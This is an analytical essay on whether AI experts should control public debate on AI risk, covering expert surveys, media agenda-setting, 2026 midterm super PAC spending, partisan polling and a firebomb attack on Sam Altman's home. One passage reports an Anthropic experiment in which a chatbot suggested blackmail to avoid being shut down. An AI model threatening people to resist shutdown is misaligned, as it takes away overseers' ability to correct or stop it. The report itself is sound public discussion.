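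The objection is fair but limited. A median of 5% could come from a field where everyone says 5%, or from one split between people who say zero and people who say 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that question wording, the choice of respondents and the numbers they have already seen can distort expert surveys. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

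But asking people for their single greatest worry also leaves out information. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening, so the 3% and the 5% can both be correct. Numerical estimates at least show how far apart people are, which words like "serious" and "small" would not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

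### How much risk is acceptable

The expected-value argument is weaker if experts' values differ from the public's. Brauner and colleagues measured something close to such a difference by estimating how strongly people's ratings of risk and usefulness predicted their overall verdict. Usefulness counted about three times as much as risk among the experts, but only about twice as much among the public. Neither ratio is a mistake, and no one could work out which to adopt by learning more about AI.

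People also differ in which harms they care about. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for their thinking. In O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison, AI researchers and the British public most often picked the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This suggests that the two groups' values aren't very different. Experts can tell people what they are likely to lose under a given policy, but that doesn't settle whether to adopt it, just as a surgeon's better knowledge of the odds doesn't settle whether a patient should have an operation.

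### Reasons to discount expert opinion

Someone who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction convincing is more likely to become a safety researcher, and someone excited by AI is more likely to build it, so each profession's opinion partly reflects who joined. Survey respondents also select themselves, and only about 5% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey. Every profession selects its members, and this doesn't show that their beliefs are false. But it does make a consensus among safety researchers weaker evidence than the same consensus in a group that people had joined for other reasons.

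Employers and funders can also bias what experts say. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion and has lost some early allies in the safety movement. An employee might play down the danger to protect the business, or play it up to make the product sound powerful. Safety charities have an interest in stressing the danger, since many of their donors give because they worry about extinction. But some warnings clearly go against the speaker's interest. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger spoke out against the industry that pays him. Conflicts of interest are more a reason to look for such warnings, and for academics who take no money from either side, than to dismiss everyone paid by a company or charity.

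Experts may also share assumptions without noticing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks when prominent forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Only one of them moved the date closer during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did so. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts closer again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, whereas even the most bullish had recently given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasters may copy one another, but they also read the same news, and independent observers would move together too if the news were striking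 enough. Outsiders can help catch errors that a group has missed. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how it had reported one of its survey questions after the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

Experts disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong about something important. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods, which is roughly what the largest companies are relying on, was unlikely to produce AGI. A defender of the worried experts can answer that disagreement doesn't eliminate the risk. If someone gives the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration only a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics 90%, that person's estimate of the risk should be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 2.1%, which is still alarming. This is a good argument for taking the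 danger seriously, but it doesn't support expert control of the debate, because whoever controls the debate must decide which group the public hears.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson can do when two experts disagree about something the layperson can't assess directly. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified third parties think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

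Laypeople may not follow a technical argument, but they can often tell whether one expert has answered the other's objections. Goldman warned that a quick and polished reply may only reflect practice in debating. Much of the dispute about extinction uses ordinary language, so a careful reader can judge it better than a dispute about particle physics. However, the two sides in the tournament also heard each other's arguments, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

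The number of experts who agree can be misleading, because their opinions may not be independent. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing. Suppose that each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that a layperson initially thinks yes and no equally likely. One expert who says yes raises the probability of yes to 80%. A second who reached the same answer independently raises it to 16/17, or about 94%. If the second would have repeated the first's answer whether it was right or wrong, the probability stays at 80%. Most real experts fall somewhere in between. The famous signatures on the 2023 extinction statement are therefore stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Sutskever, for example, was once Hinton's student.

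Credentials don't settle the matter either. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of extinction. A layperson can look into experts' interests more easily, but as the cases above show, those interests favour different conclusions.

Goldman put most hope in track records as a way for laypeople to judge experts. Most people may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked in the same way, and on their record so far, a layperson should trust AI experts more than the public about the next few years, while expecting even the experts to underestimate how fast AI will improve. Estimates of the chance of extinction can't be checked this way. The nearest substitute is to check earlier events that the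 rival theories predict differently. The purpose of the adversarial collaboration was to find such events, and its questions resolve by 2030.

All of this assumes that experts argue, reveal their interests and make predictions in public. If they agreed to keep their doubts private and present a common view, they might still be right, but the public would lose most of its ways of checking whether they were.

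## How much control do experts have over the debate now?

No group of experts can now decide what the public hears about AI risk, although some can still decide when the public learns a particular fact. People who want experts to keep control of the debate assume that experts still have it. Experts did have something close to it for some years on one subject, the danger of extinction, mostly because few other people were interested, but they lost it as many others joined in.

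### Choosing the subject

Agenda-setting is the media's influence over which subjects people think about. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, trace the idea to a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who found that the news had a good deal of influence on what people thought about and less on what they concluded. If newspapers cover data centres every day for a month, more readers will think data centres are important, but some of those readers will want to ban them while others will want one in their town.

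Political scientists have since disagreed about how strong the effect is. Two American researchers argued in 2008 that it might have become minimal in the United States, where people can choose outlets that suit the views they already hold. But a later Swedish study found that issues with heavy coverage in the traditional news still came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues with little coverage didn't. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) adds that coverage especially influences opinion on new technologies that ordinary people have little experience of. If so, that influence may weaken as more people use AI themselves.

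Setting the agenda is therefore much less than control, since it doesn't settle who else will speak or what readers will conclude.

### Who has led the debate

Experts set the agenda on AI risk at first. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study when and how people came to associate AI with danger. They found that people mostly saw the danger as existential, and that this idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014 because of experts' public statements rather than any actual disaster. The timing fits, since Bostrom's book and Hawking's warnings date from that year. But Hawking was a physicist, so people may have been responding to his fame as much as to any knowledge he had of AI. The experts also had little competition for attention, because no AI disaster on the scale of a nuclear accident had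 happened.

Bruinsma and colleagues studied opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, they kept the 74 that were mainly about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. The other four came from authors who worked in both industry and academia. Only 11 pieces were mainly about long-term risks such as extinction. Academics wrote eight of those, and politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. The researchers conclude that an academic elite was leading the debate, which is unusual in a country where political parties have traditionally shaped opinion.

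However, the academics who warned of extinction were not the ones who build AI. Computer scientists wrote more pieces than any other discipline and none of them was about long-term risk. Mathematicians wrote four, all by the same person. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, pieces on short-term risks such as biased police software multiplied faster than pieces on long-term ones. A handful of people could get extinction into the newspapers, then, but they couldn't make it the main topic. (One of the researchers had co-written two of the 74 pieces, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. Her colleagues classified those two.)

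In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. They identified 1,247 quoted speakers, of whom 30% came from business, 30% from science and 12% from politics. They say this doesn't support the common fear that industry leads the debate.

Business had a clearer lead in practical knowledge of AI, the most common kind of expertise to reach readers. Of the speakers the researchers counted as real experts on the technology, about 41% had practical experience of developing AI, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% offered moral judgements, and only 20% offered scientific knowledge of how the systems work. Journalists quoted scientists about as often as businesspeople, but many of the scientists discussed ethics, which left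 companies to explain what their own products could do. The researchers treat this classification as tentative because two people applying it didn't always agree.

They also found that a public statement can change who gets quoted. Ordinary users dominated the early coverage. In April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause, developers overtook them, and people making moral arguments narrowly did too. The change doesn't seem to have lasted. No individual dominated the coverage. Elon Musk and Sam Altman each accounted for under 3% of the quoted speakers.

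Industry has been more prominent in English-language news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times coverage worked in commercial technology. But journalists don't simply repeat industry's claims. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was mostly cautious, though it was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

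None of these studies measures what readers came to believe, and all the German and Swedish material predates the events of 2026. The studies do suggest that "expert control" could mean different things. Safety researchers and a few academics started the public discussion of extinction, while company employees have had more say over how people understand the technology itself.

### Who competes to define the issue in 2026

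Company leaders are still unusually able to make news, as Amodei's call for a slowdown showed. But Coxon had drawn an enormous audience four days earlier by attacking the companies, and in that November's midterm elections many people with no expertise in AI spent heavily to define the issue.

Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts their spending on AI's behalf or against it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker and arrives at $72.3 million by 6 November. Of this, $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or less industry power. Gage's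 guide describes the main groups:

| Group | Aim | Main backers | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
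| Public First | Binding safety rules for the leading AI companies | Anthropic ($40 million to an associated nonprofit); Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making AI industry money politically toxic | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

These totals don't cover everything. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays a finding that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Meta separately put $45 million into fighting state AI bills and $65 million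 into two further committees, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit that received its donation from using the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

This spending gave the groups surprisingly little control over the debate. In June's Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which his opponents presumably wanted to keep off the agenda. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge this was a sign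 that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

AI super PACs also lost their largest bet on a close general-election race. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The AI committees were modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that the crypto industry's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

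This is little comfort to the safety side. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of a good year for the party. Most of Public First's Republicans lost despite the safety movement's support.

Politicians have their own reasons to take up the issue. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, argues that the party lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 by writing President Trump's AI accord into law. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56% of respondents in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their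 vote.

Campaign groups have turned to online creators to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Sponsors can pay for a video on their topic without the presenter sharing their view, and Green said he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

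### Does silence leave the field to others?

Some people conclude that if experts keep quiet, industry and populists will define the issue without them. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Transformer suggested the attack may have been a foreseeable result of technical experts warning about AI risk before they had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action.

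Experts can keep an issue off the agenda by staying silent only while nobody else has a reason to raise it. In 2025, when efforts to build a popular movement were at an early stage, Leicht advised against them. By the autumn of 2026, candidates, super PACs and companies were already in the public debate, and experts who stayed out would have left it to them. Anyone who wants experts to withdraw now has to explain why these other participants would do better without them.

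It is less clear that experts can fill the gap by speaking up. Safety researchers spoke publicly between 2023 and 2026, through two famous statements, a bestselling book and a much-publicised resignation. Yet *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes an election in which the anger was about data centres, and Sledge also mentions fear for jobs. This is roughly what one would expect from agenda-setting. Experts helped get people thinking about AI, and people then connected it to things they already cared about.

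*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* raises a different doubt, whether a better-informed public would make anyone more accountable. The ballot measures are some evidence that it can, since voters used them to restrict data centres directly. But those votes were local and covered only data centres. Voters have had no comparable chance to decide how companies train their most powerful models.

Experts also have influence beyond their own audience, because other people use their facts and vocabulary. At a training event in Berkeley for creators, speakers recommended looking for video ideas in research papers, including those from the companies they want governments to restrain. One speaker, Drew Spartz, had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title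 with "murder", based on a detail buried in the paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

So experts who stay silent in public are still part of the debate if they keep publishing, but other people choose which of their findings matter and what to call them. An expert who thinks "murder" is the wrong word can object only by joining the discussion, and will probably reach a smaller audience.

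### What experts can still control

Company employees have the most control because they have inside information, such as the details of the OpenAI incident. This control lasts until an employee talks or an outsider investigates, and it doesn't stop people from discussing what they already know. Company employees also have stronger commercial reasons than other experts to misuse their control.

Safety researchers outside the companies have much less control. They can agree on a message and put a subject in the news for a while, as they did in 2023. They and their funders can also influence some of the people who carry the message. The fellowship that held the Berkeley event required creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, though creators could meet this requirement by covering jobs instead of extinction. Researchers can't keep opponents out of the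 debate. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI and has started a super PAC of his own.

Academics and forecasters mostly depend on journalists and creators to quote them, and there is no sign that they could agree on what to keep quiet about. In the expected-value model, any attempt to manage the whole debate therefore has a low chance of success. A company trying to hide a single incident for a few weeks is more likely to succeed, but governments usually take much longer to settle a policy.

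## Does a wider debate become a worse one?

A wider debate could lead people to believe more falsehoods, adopt whatever view their party holds, worry about the wrong risks, demand policies that don't help, or turn to violence. These problems can occur separately. For example, a public divided by party may still be right on average, and people can worry about the right risk but demand a law that doesn't reduce it. The best evidence that the debate has got worse is about party division, and even that is only a few months old.

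### Less accurate beliefs

The post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* says misconceptions are likely to spread more easily in a popular debate than in one among a few officials. Leicht similarly thinks organisers can build a movement only on very simple claims. He takes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a sign of what those claims will be like.

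But most Americans don't accept that claim. YouGov (2026) asked them about a version of it around the beginning of June, without attributing it to anyone, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. A milder claim gets far more support. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from that September in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The two results are compatible, because people can think a disaster possible without thinking it certain. Some respondents may be exaggerating the risk, since 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave outcomes as bad as extinction about a 5% chance. But "could" is ambiguous, and another 22% in the same poll saw a very small risk or none, which most safety researchers would consider an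 underestimate.

Nobody can score beliefs about extinction, so a fairer test is whether the public still understands what AI can do now. It seems to. Anthropic's August 2026 survey, which followed more than three years of public argument, found that the public and the company's staff largely agreed about AI's present abilities. They might have agreed even more without the argument, but people also learn about AI by using it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026.

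### Beliefs that follow party

The mass-movement post gives two reasons to fear politicisation. If one party becomes "pro-safety" and the other "anti-safety", safety advocates will find it hard to work with the anti-safety party. The pro-safety party will also fit AI policy into its ideology, and legitimate concerns that don't fit will get less attention. The author thinks that people outside government who profit from anger do most of the polarising, and that politicians often cooperate on subjects the public ignores, such as corn subsidies and copyright extensions.

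Climate change is a severe example of this, because people who know more science can be more divided about it. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their scientific knowledge and their skill with numbers. People with egalitarian and communal values were much more worried than people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, and the gap was widest among those with the highest scores. Overall, concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for scientific literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If people disagreed because some of them didn't understand the science, those with higher scores should have been more worried and agreed with one another more. The researchers' explanation is that one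 person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person the respect of friends, so people use their abilities to defend what their group believes.

The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show that scientific skill causes the division. Climate change was also a partisan subject long before 2012, and the survey doesn't show whether scientists' warnings made it one. But the survey is evidence against the hope that experts can prevent polarisation just by explaining AI better. It also gives no reason to think that clever people in a closed discussion would avoid it. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has argued that many of the positions common in the AI safety community already serve as signs of membership.

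AI didn't follow the same course at first. Since 2021 Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans used to be the more worried party. In 2023, the year of the open letters, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. The gap between the parties therefore closed during two years of public warnings, although it may open again with Democrats as the more worried party.

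A question that Pew Research Center has repeated suggests that Republicans and Democrats are moving apart on AI. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more, falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats. That is unsurprising, since a Republican president had replaced a Democrat. But the leading AI companies were much the same in both years, so the change of government doesn't explain the shift in confidence in companies as easily.

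The polls from 2026 on the pace of AI seem to show the parties diverging quickly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of them, four of which have results by party. The table combines those four with three others by YouGov and gives the percentage of each party who think AI is moving too fast, or who want companies to slow down or stop.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster and sample | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
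|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Fox News, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 64 | 54 | 10 |
| 9–11 May | Economist/YouGov, Americans | Is AI development moving too fast? | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| 29 May–1 June | Economist/YouGov, 1,604 adult citizens | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| 25–27 July | Economist/YouGov, 1,559 adult citizens | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 68 | 56 | 12 |
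| 16–18 September | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Should AI companies slow down or stop? | 68 | 41 | 27 |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast? | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| 2–5 October | Economist/YouGov, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 82 | 59 | 23 |

The gap in October was more than twice the gap in January, but the two polls asked different things. Fox News asked about the use of AI, and YouGov asked about AI's progress. Someone who is sick of chatbots at work and has never thought about AI research might say yes only to Fox's question. The pollsters also define the parties differently, since AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

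Wording alone can change poll results a great deal. In mid-September, 55% of adults told CBS News that AI companies should slow down or stop. About a week later, 77% said so to Quinnipiac University, which asked about a halt or slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated". Mentioning other countries matters too. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But Americans were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

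The question that YouGov repeated is better evidence. In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to say too quickly. The gap was 12 points in July and 23 in October. If each party makes up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the change from 5 to 23 is roughly 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though it could easily explain the change from 5 to 12. The October poll sampled registered voters, who probably care more about politics than other citizens do, and this may explain some of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because the two September polls found similar gaps among adults in general.

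Between July and October, the share of Republicans who were worried rose from 56% to 59%, while the share of Democrats rose from 68% to 82%. During that time, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea. Hendrix cites a report that Democrats "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack. Democratic voters may have been following their politicians. They may also have heard the same news as Republicans and had better reason to be alarmed, since people who don't trust the government to regulate AI should worry more about its pace.

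The division is far from complete. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differ more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a poll from the same month that gave Republicans a small lead.

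Politico's poll suggests that the parties' voters disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, while 58% and 44% wanted a pause. But the size of the gap also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

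The parties might have divided over AI even if safety advocates had stayed out of politics. Elmore wrote in 2023 that AI was going to become political whether or not they got involved. Her nightmare was that Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI", and that his opponents would then start to identify with speeding it up. Trump has since taken the opposite side, and Democrats have moved towards slowing down. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. The mass-movement post partly concedes the point, and questions whether a few "nerds" arguing online are enough to make politicians take sides.

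The history of the insider strategy supports Elmore and McCoy. Voters had little to do with President Biden's 2023 executive order, and his successor still rescinded it. However, the largest gaps in the polls appeared just after the loudest public warnings so far. Experts might have delayed the split by keeping quiet in September, but it is hard to see how they could have stopped either party from taking a position on an industry that was spending tens of millions of dollars on the election.

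### Attention to the wrong risks

Some critics of a wider debate worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, while others worry that everyday complaints will crowd out discussion of extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about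 immediate harms.

These experiments are good evidence that one fear doesn't simply displace another. But even if people can worry about both risks at once, the two may still compete for front-page space and for time in parliament. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of coverage could have a different effect.

Other polls are consistent with this result. In a Gallup survey (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. According to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the year to September. Both increases came while warnings of extinction were getting more attention than ever.

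Leicht has the second fear, which the experiments do little to settle. He thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract a mass following, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. Because these causes are more popular and easier to act on, he expects them to gradually take over when leaders can't say what members should do about extinction, turning the movement into an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn's elections, when voters were angrier about data centres than about extinction. If environmental harm became the movement's main cause, it could also deepen the party split, since it is one of the subjects on which the parties differ most.

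McCoy argues that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are responses to problems with the same cause, a group of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. This argument makes it easier to build a coalition, but it also redefines the problem. MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, and that would remain true if a fully accountable government built one. People who want to take AI away from billionaires and people who want nobody to build it can protest together for a while, but a proposal for a public AI laboratory would divide them.

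The mass-movement post also raises the problem that most people won't care about such a strange and remote risk until AI has done severe harm, when it may be too late. In January 2026 the evidence seemed to support this. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Public attention to the danger then jumped in September, after the incident with OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation. People had needed something concrete to react to, but it didn't have to be close to a catastrophe.

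### Bad policy demands

Leicht's main argument against a movement is that it can't keep up with what good policy requires. Specialists don't yet know which rules would make AI safe, and the answer changes with the technology. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would be unworkable today, as would one for strict rules on any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A small group of experts can drop such a demand within weeks, but members of a movement may see dropping it as a betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and could not transfer their support to anything else.

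A movement also needs to know whether it is winning. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction that way. Some apparent victories may even do harm, such as persuading companies to use their most advanced models only internally. And if the public just wants "AI regulation", politicians can pass something popular that does little for safety.

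Elmore replies that campaigners don't have to write laws, only make clear what a law should achieve, while legislators and specialists work out the details. She wants a global pause on the most advanced models until it is safe to continue, because the message is short and applies to every kind of harm, and because a pause would make companies prove that their products are safe. She doesn't mind if regulation is clumsy, because she wants the delay. She cites an estimate that American government agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and she would consider a few years' delay to AI a godsend.

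The Quinnipiac poll shows some support for her approach. It found that 30% of Americans want companies to stop until someone can evaluate safety, and another 47% want them to slow down until then. This demand doesn't depend on any particular model or number of operations, so it wouldn't go out of date as quickly as the ones Leicht describes. But it doesn't specify who does the evaluation or what counts as passing, so a company could claim to have met it with a weak test.

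Elmore also concedes that a pause could go wrong. If a law limits computing power while researchers keep finding better training methods, the first large training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. She proposes raising the permitted amount of computing power on a schedule. This is the kind of technical detail that Leicht expects a crowd to overlook, though a citizens' assembly with time to study it might not. The disagreement is over whether a crude delay is better than no delay. Someone who thinks it is can accept a good deal of confusion in a movement, unlike someone who thinks the wrong pause could make things worse.

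They also disagree about how campaigners affect the experts who work with officials. Leicht expects opponents to blame all safety advocates for the movement's worst moments, and to dismiss real public concern as manufactured. He accepts research showing that radical activists can help moderates, but only where people see the two as clearly separate, which is difficult when the same funders pay for both. Elmore draws on her experience of campaigning for animals to argue that outside pressure makes companies more willing to deal with reasonable people inside. The Humane League, for example, has targeted the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media, while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in a company developing meat without slaughter.

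Leicht prefers several narrow organisations to one broad movement. He praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups also campaign in public, so his proposal would change who mobilises citizens and on which issues, without restricting what anyone hears.

### Violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence.

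People who blame public warnings can point to what the suspect wrote. Transformer's article spells out how someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone might conclude that burning down an executive's house is the lesser evil. It also explains why organisations worry about language like Sherman's remark about burning down the labs, made well before the attack.

The article itself puts more blame on the lack of political outlets. It argues that most people have no means of changing the course of AI, and that organising gives angry people an alternative to attempting murder. Its main evidence is that the climate movement has told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, without producing the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect because climate change has millions of causes and no obvious person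 to attack, while warnings about AI often concern a handful of companies with famous chief executives.

The facts of the case don't fit either explanation neatly. The suspect was already posting in PauseAI's forum, so if he lacked an outlet, it wasn't because he had no campaign to join. But the movement was small, and a protest in San Francisco the month before had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. Executives also face violence from people who have no fear of extinction. A gunman killed the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, and many of the people who cheered the attack on Altman online seem to have been angry at the rich. Police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the fire, and they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

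Even if fear of extinction did motivate this attack, one case is weak evidence about whether warnings make attacks more common. Suppose, for illustration, that AI executives would face an average of 0.2 attacks a year without public warnings and one a year with them. If attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one in a given year is about 16% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that warnings have this effect or none should therefore become only about 69% confident that they have it, even though the supposed effect is a fivefold increase. The theory about outlets has the same weakness, because nobody knows how many attacks a larger movement would have prevented or inspired.

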